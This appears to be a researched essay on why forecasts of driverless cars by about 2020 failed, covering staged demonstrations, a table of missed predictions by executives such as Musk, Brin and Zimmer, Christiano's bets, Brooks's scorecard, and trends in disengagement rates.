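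Otto's demonstration was bolder than Tesla's in one respect. The man in Tesla's film could have grabbed the wheel in a second, but Otto's driver would have had to climb back into his seat first. The trip was still not driverless, because he was there to watch the system, but Otto must have been fairly confident that he would not have to take over at short notice. Even so, a truck that failed dangerously once every 1,000 miles, or on about one such trip in nine, would probably have completed this one.

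Lior Ron, one of Otto's founders, said that Otto had wanted the trip to show "that the basic building blocks of the technology are here", and the drive supported that claim well. In their joint announcement, the companies went much further, declaring that self-driving long-haul trucks "are here now" and offered opportunities that could be "fully unlocked in the next few years". To support this larger claim, they would have needed results from ordinary loads, in ordinary traffic and bad weather, and the announcement contained none. At the time, Otto had fewer than ten test trucks on the road.

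### Experiments and displays

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguishes an experiment, whose result is in doubt, from a display, which its organisers have prepared to succeed. The two can look identical to an audience. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) discusses a British example. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) sent spent nuclear fuel across the country by rail in steel flasks, and in July 1984 it drove a diesel train into one of these flasks at 100 mph. Millions of people watched on television. The flask held, and the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, said that anyone who still had doubts was "not going to be convinced by anything".

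The CEGB staged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel, as it explained in *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a brochure issued on the day. It was not trying to find out whether the flask would hold. The crash was part of a four-year programme costing £4 million, and one head-on collision could not show how a flask would fare in every possible accident. The CEGB's confidence may have been justified, but the justification was in the rest of the programme, which the television audience did not see.

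Viewers of Tesla's film also had good reason to assume that the run they saw was typical, but the unseen test runs were less impressive. The engineers knew how often people had taken over during those runs, while viewers knew only about the one that went well.

In December 1984 American engineers deliberately crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 in California to test a fuel designed to prevent or suppress fire after a crash. They had rehearsed for four years, but the experiment "went up in smoke", according to Air Facts Journal's *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016). The audience saw the failure because the engineers had only one aircraft to crash and could not do another take.

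A company that films a car on an ordinary street takes much less risk of that kind. It can keep filming until it has a good run, and it need not disclose the others. Otto's trip was similar, because the companies announced it five days after it happened. Colorado officials and the police would have known about a failure, but the companies would have had no reason to announce it.

### What a prepared drive can still prove

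A successful drive still shows that a computer can complete the route, even if it took a hundred attempts. It also shows that the software can handle every part of the route at least some of the time. Elluswamy and Ron both defended their companies' drives as proof of what was possible, and in that narrow sense they were right.

Tesla's film showed that a prototype with a map of the route could complete one commute. It did not show whether Tesla could build a car that made the same trip every day without supervision, and other people's trips as well. To judge that, viewers needed to know about the failures that Tesla had left out.

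Some demonstrations, such as DARPA's contests, were much closer to experiments. DARPA had nothing to sell, and it fixed the date in advance. It kept the courses secret from the teams until shortly before the start, so they could practise on similar ground but not on the course itself. Each car got one attempt in the final, so teams could not discard a bad run.

Under these rules, DARPA counted the cars that broke down as well as those that finished, so outsiders could tell from the finishing rates how often the best robot cars of the day failed, though only at the tasks DARPA set.

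## Who forecast driverless cars by about 2020, and what did they promise?

People who promised self-driving cars by about 2020 had different products in mind. Some meant driver assistance on highways, with the owner still watching the road. Some meant driverless taxis confined to one city. Others meant a private car that would take its owner anywhere while the owner slept. According to Rinehart (2024) in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, Tesla was selling highway assistance by the end of 2015, and Waymo was the first company to offer the public a driverless service, in October 2020. Brooks notes that in January 2026 no company even claimed to have a car that could drive itself anywhere. A forecast that did not specify the product could be judged right or wrong depending on who scored it.

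### Brin, Nissan and Urmson

On 25 September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, rode to Google's headquarters in a self-driving Toyota Prius and signed a law on testing such cars. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told the audience that a broad group of employees would try the cars within a year and that the public would have them "several years after that". Mountain View Voice (2012), the local newspaper, also quotes his best-known line, that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, which means 2017 at the latest. But *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea 2012), the Associated Press report on the same event, includes a prediction that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade, or by 2022.

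Both reports may be accurate. "Experience" could mean a ride with an employee at the wheel, which Uber began offering in Pittsburgh in 2016, while "commercially available" suggests a finished product. Critics can judge Brin against a five-year deadline for a driverless car, although his defenders can cite Waymo's taxis near Phoenix if the deadline was ten years.

Brin also qualified his famous prediction. According to a news report reposted as *Google Is Known for Setting Ambitious Targets for Itself*, he was reluctant to "overpromise" and joked that the engineers in the room looked stressed as he answered. He told the audience that the software still handed control to the driver in construction zones. The cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a "safety critical intervention", which he called "not good enough".

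In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020", but did not specify whether the driver could stop watching the road. The technology it was demonstrating could keep to a highway lane, change lanes and avoid collisions. The company wrote of "less input from the driver", which sounds like assistance, but also of "true independence" for old and disabled people, which would require a car that needs no driver. Carlos Ghosn, the chief executive, committed the company only to "be ready to introduce" the technology. The news report *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013) went further, describing the prospect of motorists leaving their cars' computers "fully in charge".

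Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, said in his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, that a launch date was "hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then showed a picture of his two sons, the elder of whom was 11 and would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," Urmson said, and the audience laughed.

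Urmson stated an aim and gave no probability of achieving it. BBC News' *TED 2015* (2015) presented it as his motivation for making sure the technology was "standard on roads within five years". That is a far larger claim, because a teenager in Silicon Valley could do without a licence if driverless taxis served his neighbourhood, even if the rest of the country had none. But Urmson encouraged the larger claim that October. According to Fortune (2015), he indicated about four years when asked when people might be able to buy such a car, and mentioned his son again.

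By 2019 Urmson was running his own self-driving company, Aurora, and had become much more cautious. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a Slate interview in which he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, robots in "a handful of cities and towns" within five to ten, and 30 to 50 years before they were everywhere. The near-term part of that forecast was about right. Brooks cites an estimate that Waymo had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities in August 2025.

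### Baidu, Lyft and the car companies

Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced in December 2015 that the public would be able to ride in its driverless cars within three years and that it would begin mass production within five (Caixin, *Baidu Says Public Can Try Driverless Cars within Three Years*, 2015). Wang Jing, the senior vice-president in charge, repeated the five-year figure the next June, which pushed the target back six months, though Fortune (2016) called it an escalation of the company's ambitions. In September another Baidu executive told Fortune (2016) that the company aimed to have a commercial vehicle in three years and mass production in five, which put mass production nine months later than first announced.

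The American ride-hailing company Lyft made the easiest promise to check, because it could count its own rides. In a September 2016 essay, *Lyft Co-Founder*, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving fleets would "account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) summarises his stages: fixed routes from 2017, flexible routes below 25 mph from 2018, and full autonomy after that, with every Lyft ride driverless within ten years. Zimmer expected people to give up their own cars because driverless rides would cost less than owning one (Krisher 2016, *Exec*). In a set of slides, Lyft forecast a billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025.

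Zimmer's forecast required much more than working software. Somebody had to build, insure and maintain enough cars to carry more than half of Lyft's passengers across the country, and regulators in many states had to let them operate. Even if engineers had finished a dependable driverless taxi in 2018, Lyft might well have missed its target. Lyft closed its self-driving project in 2021, the forecast's target year.

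According to Rinehart, General Motors, which owned the self-driving company Cruise, planned to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford planned to do so by 2021. Nobody inside such a car could take over the driving, but the promises left open where the cars would work. Gizmodo, in a 2021 review of failed forecasts, describes Ford's planned vehicles as robotaxis, which suggests a service with limits rather than cars for private owners. Neither company met its date. Hiltzik, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, names Uber among the firms that were predicting self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest.

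Some of the forecasts later counted as failures were more modest than later writers suggested. Rinehart includes Honda among the companies that expected to be producing self-driving cars by 2020. But according to Gizmodo, Honda said in 2017 that it planned only a Level 3 car by 2020, which would still need a human ready to take over. Honda introduced the car in March 2021, about three months late.

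### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk made more of these forecasts than anyone else. In October 2014 he expected Tesla's cars to handle 90% of their owners' miles the following year, mainly on highways. This forecast of driver assistance was fairly good, since Tesla released highway Autopilot in October 2015.

In the same month of 2014 he also forecast that in 2023 a car's owner would be able to go to sleep and wake up at the destination. Every date he gave over the next five years was earlier than that. In October 2015 he expected the technology for full autonomy in about three years, and that December he expected it in about two. In June 2016 he said autonomous driving was basically a solved problem. He put complete autonomy less than two years away and said regulators would need at least another year.

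In May 2017, Elon Musk thought drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. In November 2018, he expected full self-driving the next year, and in July 2020 he was confident that Tesla would have the basic functions of Level 5 autonomy by that December.

Musk often distinguished between when the technology would be ready and when regulators would approve it, which made his forecasts hard to refute while every Tesla still had a supervising driver. His promise of October 2016 was easier to check. He said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch", even to recharge. Tesla missed that deadline, although the promise required only one successful demonstration.

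In late 2018 Musk conceded that a general solution that worked well everywhere was "extremely difficult", as Brown reports in *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving*. In April 2019 he predicted "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020. Rodney Brooks (2020) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat all the Tesla robotaxis in service at the end of 2020. Some of Tesla's investors later sued over Musk's statements about autonomy. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

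### Fourteen forecasts compared

Newspapers and analysts also made forecasts. Rinehart recalls that The Guardian told readers to expect to be a "permanent backseat driver" by 2020. In 2016 Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. Gizmodo points out that not all of these cars were expected to be fully autonomous, but Business Insider also expected cars that could handle every situation on the road to debut in 2019. The consulting firm McKinsey was more careful in 2017. It thought Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, in particular places and uses, and warned that testing them against enough uncommon situations might take years.

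| Forecaster | Made | Promise | What would count as success | Due | Met on time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept 2012 | People can "experience this" within five years | Unclear: a supervised ride or a driverless one | 2017 | Only with a safety driver |
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | "Commercially-viable Autonomous Drive" in several models | Unclear: highway assistance or a driverless car | 2020 | Not as a driverless car |
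| Elon Musk, Tesla | Oct 2014 | "90 percent of your miles can be on auto" | Driver assistance, mainly on highways | 2015 | Partly |
| Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His son will not get a driving licence | Unclear: a local taxi or a private car | Late 2019 | No |
| Baidu | Dec 2015 | Mass production within five years | Driverless cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | No |
| Elon Musk | Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy in approximately two years" | A private car that drives anywhere | 2017 | No |
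| Elon Musk | Jan 2016 | Owners can summon a car "from across the country" | An empty private car crosses the US | Jan 2018 | No |
| Business Insider | 2016 | Cars that handle every situation on the road | A private car that drives anywhere | 2019 | No |
| Zimmer, Lyft | Sept 2016 | "The majority of Lyft rides" | A driverless taxi service across the US | 2021 | No |
| Elon Musk | Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | One demonstration drive | End of 2017 | No |
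| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | The driver can look away within set limits | 2020 | About three months late |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 vehicles "will probably appear" | Driverless vehicles within set limits | 2022 | Yes |
| Elon Musk | May 2017 | Drivers can sleep in "about two years" | A private car that needs no supervision | 2019 | No |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis" | A very large driverless taxi service | 2020 | No |

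The forecasts that came true, or nearly did, were for driver assistance, a Level 3 car, and a Level 4 vehicle confined to certain places. Every forecast of a private car that could drive anywhere failed. The table is not a fair sample of opinion, though, because Musk made six of the fourteen forecasts and people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones.

### Brooks's tally

Brooks has a longer list, which he copied on 27 March 2017 from a web page of predictions by senior executives and has shown in talks ever since. Of the twenty predictions on his slide, eighteen had fallen due by January 2026. By his count, none has come true, either by its date or since.

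His second claim depends heavily on not counting taxis that use remote assistance, such as Waymo's, as driverless. For example, one of the twenty predictions came from the chairman of Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, who said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. By then Waymo was running Level 4 taxis in five American cities. Someone who takes the prediction to be about the technology rather than Daimler's own cars could reasonably count it as correct. Daimler had lost confidence by November 2019, when its chief executive, Ola Källenius, announced a "reality check" and questioned how much money self-driving cars would earn.

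Most forecasts of driverless cars for private buyers would still be wrong under a looser definition, because carmakers were not selling such cars to the public by the promised dates. A looser definition would mainly help predictions that a taxi service would exist somewhere by the early 2020s. The eighteen failures are also weaker evidence than they seem. All the executives were forecasting the same technology, so a single delay in making it dependable made nearly all of them wrong.

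### What Brooks predicted himself

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated predictions to counter what he saw as "irrational exuberance". In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Prediction for the United States | Not before | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix in 2020, but Brooks does not count it |
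| Similar services over wider areas in ten major cities | 2025 | Correct: Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service comes close |
| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due |

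(The first date is the one in his 2020 scorecard. The 2026 scorecard has 2021.)

Brooks forecast how slowly the services would spread much more accurately than the executives did. But the form of his forecasts made them easier to get right, because "not before 2025" is correct even if the event never happens. His definitions also helped. In January 2020 he refused to count Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, partly because Chandler was not what most Americans would call a major city and partly because remote staff were monitoring the rides. Both objections were reasonable at the time. The service had about 1,500 users a month and stopped when it rained.

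Waymo's service in San Francisco is harder to reconcile with his forecast. In January 2025 he wrote that it "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032. He added that humans were still helping the cars and that, from his own rides, the choice of stopping places was less flexible than with a human driver. Those differences are real, but someone who read his prediction in 2018 would probably have expected to wait much longer for what Waymo now offers. He was one of the best-known sceptics, and on this point he was too pessimistic by about eight years.

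### Doubters inside the industry

Many people in the car industry doubted the early dates. When Urmson indicated a four-year timeline in October 2015, most car executives were predicting that a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away, according to Fortune. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025* described Zimmer's timetable as much more ambitious than that of the carmakers, who expected most consumers to start buying autonomous vehicles by 2025. The carmakers' forecast was also too early.

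Doubts had become more public by the end of 2018. Shaoshan Liu, a co-founder of the robotics company PerceptIn, told Brown that self-driving cars cost $500,000 to $1 million each to build and still did not work very well. He recommended starting at low speeds on campuses and in industrial parks. The chip designer Arm suggested that real production of fully autonomous cars for consumers might not come until 2027.

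### Christiano's bets

A bet is better evidence of how confident someone was than a public statement. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride-sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. By the deadline only Phoenix clearly qualified, and he lost.

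Paul Christiano (2023) gives the probabilities behind the bets: 60% for ten cities in April 2016, between 50% and 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018. At 60%, an even-odds bet has an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar staked, so he was willing to bet without a large advantage. He mainly wanted to test his belief that seven years is a long time and that people are too sure current limitations will last.

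Christiano's dozen lost bets all depended on much the same event, so they amount to roughly one failed forecast. He had put the chance of reaching ten cities by his deadline at 60%, which left a 40% chance of failure. A sceptic who put the chance of success at 10% would have given failure a 90% chance, so the result favours the sceptic by a little more than two to one. Looking back, Christiano thinks 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Waymo alone passed ten cities during 2026, about three years after his deadline.

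Even these bets, with money at stake, had unclear terms. Readers of his account argued over whether cities where Cruise was operating should count, since some users had to join a waiting list and many in San Francisco could ride only between 10 pm and 5 am. Some of the bets were stricter and required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in a city.

Christiano reports that almost everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people he met who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He therefore rejects the common story that experts were wildly optimistic. He thinks that story is based on company valuations, vague headlines and Musk, and that investors could sensibly back a technology with only a modest chance of success.

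### How general was the optimism?

Christiano's account is good evidence that informed doubt was easy to find in 2016, but not that most specialists shared it. His sample was small and consisted of people he happened to talk to. He also asked about ten cities by 2023, and an engineer could have thought that absurd while still expecting a good service in one city by 2020.

Some of the optimists knew the engineering well. Urmson had led the development of the car that won the Urban Challenge and ran the most advanced project in the world, yet he still aimed for it to succeed by his son's sixteenth birthday. Carmakers with decades of experience mostly expected a longer wait, although Nissan, Ford and General Motors also announced early dates.

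The public heard far more from the optimists, because a company that expects driverless taxis in three years will announce them, while an engineer who expects them in fifteen usually has nothing to announce. Brooks recalls that many readers considered his predictions very pessimistic when he published them in January 2018, but that they were beginning to seem obvious two years later. Confidence in driverless cars by about 2020 was therefore common among people who made or read public promises, but many specialists and car executives privately expected a longer wait.

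## Why did the forecasts seem reasonable at the time?

Most people who expected driverless cars by about 2020 were extrapolating from the enormous improvement in robot cars over a few years. It seemed odd that progress would stop just before the cars became useful. There were good reasons for doubt, some of them in the contest teams' papers, but a newspaper reader in 2016 would have had to look for them.

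### The pace of the contests

In March 2004 the best robot car covered 7.32 miles of desert. Nineteen months later five cars each covered 132 miles, and two years after that six cars finished a course with traffic in a mock town. The distance covered grew 18-fold between the two desert races, equivalent to doubling about every four and a half months. By October 2010 Google's cars had completed ten 100-mile routes on public roads without intervention. After that much progress in under seven years, another ten seemed like plenty of time to produce a finished product.

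Distance travelled exaggerates how quickly the cars improved, though. The 2004 figure was low partly because the leading car went off course at a hairpin bend, and a luckier run would have made the next year's gain look much smaller. DARPA also changed the task for 2007, so no single measure can track progress from the desert to the mock town and then to Californian streets.

Stanley's test record is a better measure because the task stayed roughly the same. The average distance between failures rose from 1 mile to 20 miles in seven months, so progress on desert tracks was very fast. But Stanford's engineers spent three years after the 2007 contest teaching their next car to handle pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary streets, and it still needed a safety driver afterward. Forecasters who considered how long each new condition had taken would have been more cautious than those who looked only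 at miles between failures.

A short, smooth trend can also end without warning. In an essay on mistaken predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), Brooks (2017) recalls showing research sponsors how much music a $400 iPod could store. Its storage doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone on sale that year had 256. Growth stopped once an iPod could hold anyone's music collection. Computer chips kept improving for fifty years because engineers could keep shrinking the parts without changing the yes-or-no signals they carried. Brooks saw no comparable process behind progress in AI.

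He also counted from an earlier date, 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns's team had a van that drove itself for 12 miles on a German motorway at 56 mph. By 2017, then, engineers had been demonstrating such vehicles on public roads for thirty years without putting them into service. The field had also been warned about overpromising on this technology. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1984 imagined research funding collapsing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll".

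An optimist could fairly reply that the vehicles of the 1980s and 1990s lacked laser range finders, fast computers and Google's money, so the old trend no longer applied. Extrapolating from progress since 2004 suggested that full autonomy was a few years away, while starting from 1987 suggested decades. Nobody in 2015 had a good way to choose between these estimates, which was a reason to give a wide range of dates, but most public forecasts named a single date.

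### Image recognition after 2012

The contest cars were bad at recognising things. Boss, the winner in 2007, could not tell a barrel from a stopped car, and Stanford's Junior could miss a pedestrian standing against a pole. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that revived interest in deep learning (Marcus, 2018, *Deep Learning*). In deep learning, a network with many layers adjusts itself to fit labelled examples. Engineers therefore need many pictures of cyclists instead of a written description of one, and a fleet of test cars collects such pictures every day.

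It was reasonable to think that deep learning supplied what self-driving cars had lacked. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, offered a rule of thumb in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second's thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Driving seems to consist largely of such tasks, such as seeing whether a light is red or telling a child from a bin.

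Mitchell uses Ng's rule as an example of a common mistake, which is to assume that tasks people find easy will be easy for computers. Some tasks feel easy only because people are unaware of the work their brains are doing, and perception and movement have often been harder for computers than chess. A network can also give the right label for the wrong reason. If nearly all the cyclists in its training pictures are on roads, it may learn to use the road as part of the evidence for a cyclist, and then miss one crossing a lawn. Testing it on more pictures from the same collection would not expose the fault.

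Forecasters could not have used Marcus's paper for most of their predictions, which they made before it appeared in January 2018. The paper lists ten concerns about deep learning and quotes, in an epigraph, the claim that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017", but its subject is human-level AI, not cars. A few months before it appeared, Brooks had argued that the success of deep learning was "an isolated event", thirty years in the making, and that no law determined when the next one would come.

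The sceptics who expected diminishing returns from deep learning were wrong, as it kept improving and went on to produce today's language models. But the people who predicted that improvement had less reason to expect it to make cars dependable by a particular year. A system with a good average score on photographs can still make mistakes too often to drive safely, because a car passes thousands of objects on an ordinary trip.

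### Falling disengagement rates

From January 2016, forecasters also had figures from California's first disengagement reports. Google reported 341 disengagements in about fourteen months, of which 272 were failures of the technology and 69 were the test driver's choice. Fortune (2016) wrote that Google's crash record made it "easy to believe that Google is on the cusp of deploying fleets", but that the new reports gave a clearer picture. The Los Angeles Times covered the reports under the headline *Self-driving cars aren't ready yet* (2016).

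The disengagement rate fell sharply the next year, from 341 in 424,331 miles to 124 in 635,868 miles, according to Automotive Fleet. The table adds figures from Waymo (2019) for 2017 and 2018, Claims Journal (2020) for 2019, and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, for 2020. The last column shows what would have happened if the improvement between the first two years had continued.

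| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement, Google/Waymo | Improvement on previous year | At the 2015–16 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 4.1 times | |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1.1 times | 21,000 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 2.0 times | 87,000 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 1.2 times | 359,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 2.3 times | 1.5 million |

An optimist in early 2017 could have projected the fourfold gain forward to one disengagement per 359,000 miles in 2019. The average American vehicle travels about 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes, so the cars would apparently have matched human drivers that year, and a 2020 launch would have looked cautious. Waymo encouraged this kind of reasoning. Dmitri Dolgov, the head of its self-driving technology, wrote of "dramatic improvements" and explained that engineers used each disengagement to refine the car. In 2018 Waymo's *Where the next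 10 million miles will take us* claimed that the company could "learn exponentially" by combining road tests with 10 million simulated miles a day, although its engineers were still working on heavy rain and snow.

The trend ended the following year, and by 2020 the actual figure was about a fiftieth of the extrapolated one. The four figures available by February 2019 showed an average improvement of about twofold a year. Extrapolating from that average puts the crossing point in about 2023, a much better forecast from the same method, but the companies had already made their promises.

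Even the better forecast is based on counting disengagements as crashes, though most are much less serious. Harris reported a more useful number at the time, Waymo's simulated estimate of how often its cars would have hit something if their drivers had done nothing. The estimate was 9 times in 2016 and 13 times in 2015. This is one collision per 71,000 miles, up from one per 33,000, so by this measure the cars had improved about twofold, not fourfold. Even that improvement is uncertain because there were so few simulated collisions. If the cars had not improved at all, chance alone would produce a drop in the collision rate at least that large about one time in 18.

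Companies also counted disengagements differently. According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*, Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles in the first year, Volkswagen reported 260 in 14,945, and Tesla reported none and gave no mileage. If the companies' counts were comparable, Google's car would have been 900 times as reliable as the one from Mercedes-Benz, which is hard to believe.

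A single company's report could also yield two rates. Waymo gave its 2018 figure as 11,017 miles, but Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven* gave a more favorable 16,447, apparently because the critics counted only the 76 times a test driver took control.

Descriptions of California's rule for reporting disengagements also varied. In 2016 the Los Angeles Times reported that companies had to count failures of the technology and takeovers for safety reasons. The California DMV later said the rule covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that counted only failures and safety takeovers would have reported far fewer disengagements than one that counted every deactivation.

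Testing on easy roads could make a company's disengagement rate look better, but testing on hard ones could hide real progress. Waymo said that it looked for difficult places to test and expected more disengagements when it entered new territory. It drove 45% fewer miles in California in 2017 than in 2016, and its disengagement rate barely changed. A harder mix of roads might explain why, but the published rate does not show whether it does.

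Cruise's rate fell even more sharply, from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. But its cars drove less than 5 miles in that first month, so the starting rate was based on only a handful of disengagements.

In early 2017, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, raised the more basic question of whether Waymo's car could have pulled over safely by itself when its software gave up control. A driverless car has to do that every time, but a count of disengagements doesn't show whether it could.

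California has since abandoned the measure. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking instead, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### From performance to competence

A person who drives well in town can usually cope with a flooded road, even if they have never practised on one. They know that water can hide a hole or damage the engine, and that they can turn round. A passenger who sees a machine drive well in town will tend to assume that it has the same knowledge.

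Brooks calls this confusing performance with competence, a phrase he used in 2015 in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. Inferring competence from performance works well with people. A stranger who gives clear directions can probably also explain how to pay on the bus. But in 2017 a program that correctly labelled a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not have determined whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Boss's engineers had already warned of a similar gap between performance and competence in cars that passed every listed test.

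The best objection to Brooks is that he was describing the programs of 2017, and later machines need not be as narrow. Language models can now answer his Frisbee questions. One commenter on the essay pointed out that learning methods had pushed aside decades of work on computer vision and translation in about five years, and that cars had replaced horses in less than twenty years.

His record on timing was also mixed. He wrote that self-driving cars would take "decades, not years", and guessed that they would arrive four to six decades after Dickmanns's drive, between 2027 and 2047. But Waymo opened its service near Phoenix three years after the essay, and Waymo (2026) reports over 170 million driverless miles, with more than 4 million added each week. He also noted that many cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040, which limits how soon every car can be driverless but not how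 soon somebody can ride in one. This was a strong argument against Lyft's promise about the majority of its rides, but a weak one against a taxi service in one city. In January 2025 he was still making the much safer claim that the world was not about to replace its human drivers (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related argument about AI in general, against what he called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes his definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum along which researchers have been "inching" from the start, so that even a trivial advance looks like progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey could climb higher every year,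 but it would need a rocket to reach the moon. Similarly, the gains in the desert were evidence for a car that could drive anywhere only if more of the same engineering could produce one.

Dreyfus's critics often answered him by pointing to machines. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Today's engineers usually reply that Dreyfus was attacking programs built from hand-written rules, while theirs learn from data. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) describes this reply, then criticises deep learning on other grounds.

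The strongest objection to applying the fallacy to self-driving cars is that the first steps did lead to working driverless cars. Google hired the contest winners, and the project they started now runs driverless taxis. The fallacy gives no way to distinguish early progress that leads to the goal from early progress that doesn't, so someone who relied on it in 2007 could have dismissed self-driving cars altogether. It was more useful as a warning against predicting when the last step would be finished from how long the first had taken.

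Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opens her paper with the missed forecasts for 2020 and blames them on several habits of thought, including the first-step fallacy and what McDermott called the "wishful mnemonic". McDermott complained in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead other people and himself. He thought the researcher should call it G0034 instead and then try to show that it understands anything. The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" can mislead people in the same way. Mitchell sees a larger, underlying obstacle in machines' lack of common sense, which nobody yet knew how to supply.

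A reply published soon afterwards, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that people overrate first steps but argues that narrow methods often transfer. Techniques from the Go program AlphaGo soon worked in other games, and the language model GPT-3 was already somewhat general. Waymo's cars are a stronger objection, because the company put them on the road before anyone had solved common sense. It limited where they drove, mapped the streets and employed people to respond when the cars needed guidance. This only partly answers Mitchell, because a remote worker who tells a car that the object in its lane is an empty bag is still supplying human common sense.

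### What companies stood to gain

Companies had reasons to announce early dates whether or not they believed them. A start-up with no revenue had to persuade investors that the wait would be short, and good engineers would rather join a project that seemed close to succeeding. A listed company could hope that an early date would raise its share price.

Companies also watched each other. Uber hired dozens of robotics specialists from Carnegie Mellon in 2015, and General Motors bought Cruise the next year. Outsiders could easily take these moves as a sign that insiders knew driverless cars were close. But a company can sensibly buy a start-up without expecting early success. Suppose a carmaker thought there was only a 20% chance of driverless cars by 2020, but expected to lose $10 billion if they arrived and it had none. It could justify paying up to $2 billion for a start-up that would prevent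 that loss, even if it believed the cars would probably be late, and the purchase would still alarm other carmakers.

The best documents are about Tesla, which released its film in October 2016 and began letting buyers pay in advance for full self-driving software the same month. The internal emails, the engineer's testimony about the film and Tesla's own disengagement figures are good evidence that the company oversold what its car could do at the time.

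It is less clear whether Musk believed his dates. He could have known how often the car needed help and still have sincerely expected a quick fix, particularly in a year when Cruise reported such a steep improvement. Either a salesman or a stubborn optimist would have kept promising full autonomy within a year or two after earlier deadlines had passed, as he did. The judge viewed his statements as puffery, but puffery can be sincere. Without a private estimate from the time, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

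Urmson's remark about his son is also ambiguous because he may have meant it as a target to push his team, and his audience may have heard it as a forecast.

Forecasters could make this error without having a car to sell. Christiano had none and bet his own money, yet he put the chance of driverless ride-sharing in ten cities by 2023 at 60%. The public could also get a distorted picture without any company lying. If ten founders honestly gave ten different dates, investors would tend to fund the ones who promised early results, and newspapers would tend to quote them.

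## Why do rare situations delay a car that drives well almost all the time?

In 2016 Google's test cars averaged about 5,100 miles between disengagements. Somebody who rode 10,000 miles a year in one would have seen it need help about twice a year, and might well have thought it was nearly finished. Engineers often blame the remaining delay on the long tail, meaning the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of a car encountering a mirror ball (Tech Brew, 2026). Few engineers would think to prepare a car for that, but a fleet that drives far enough will keep encountering things nobody prepared for.

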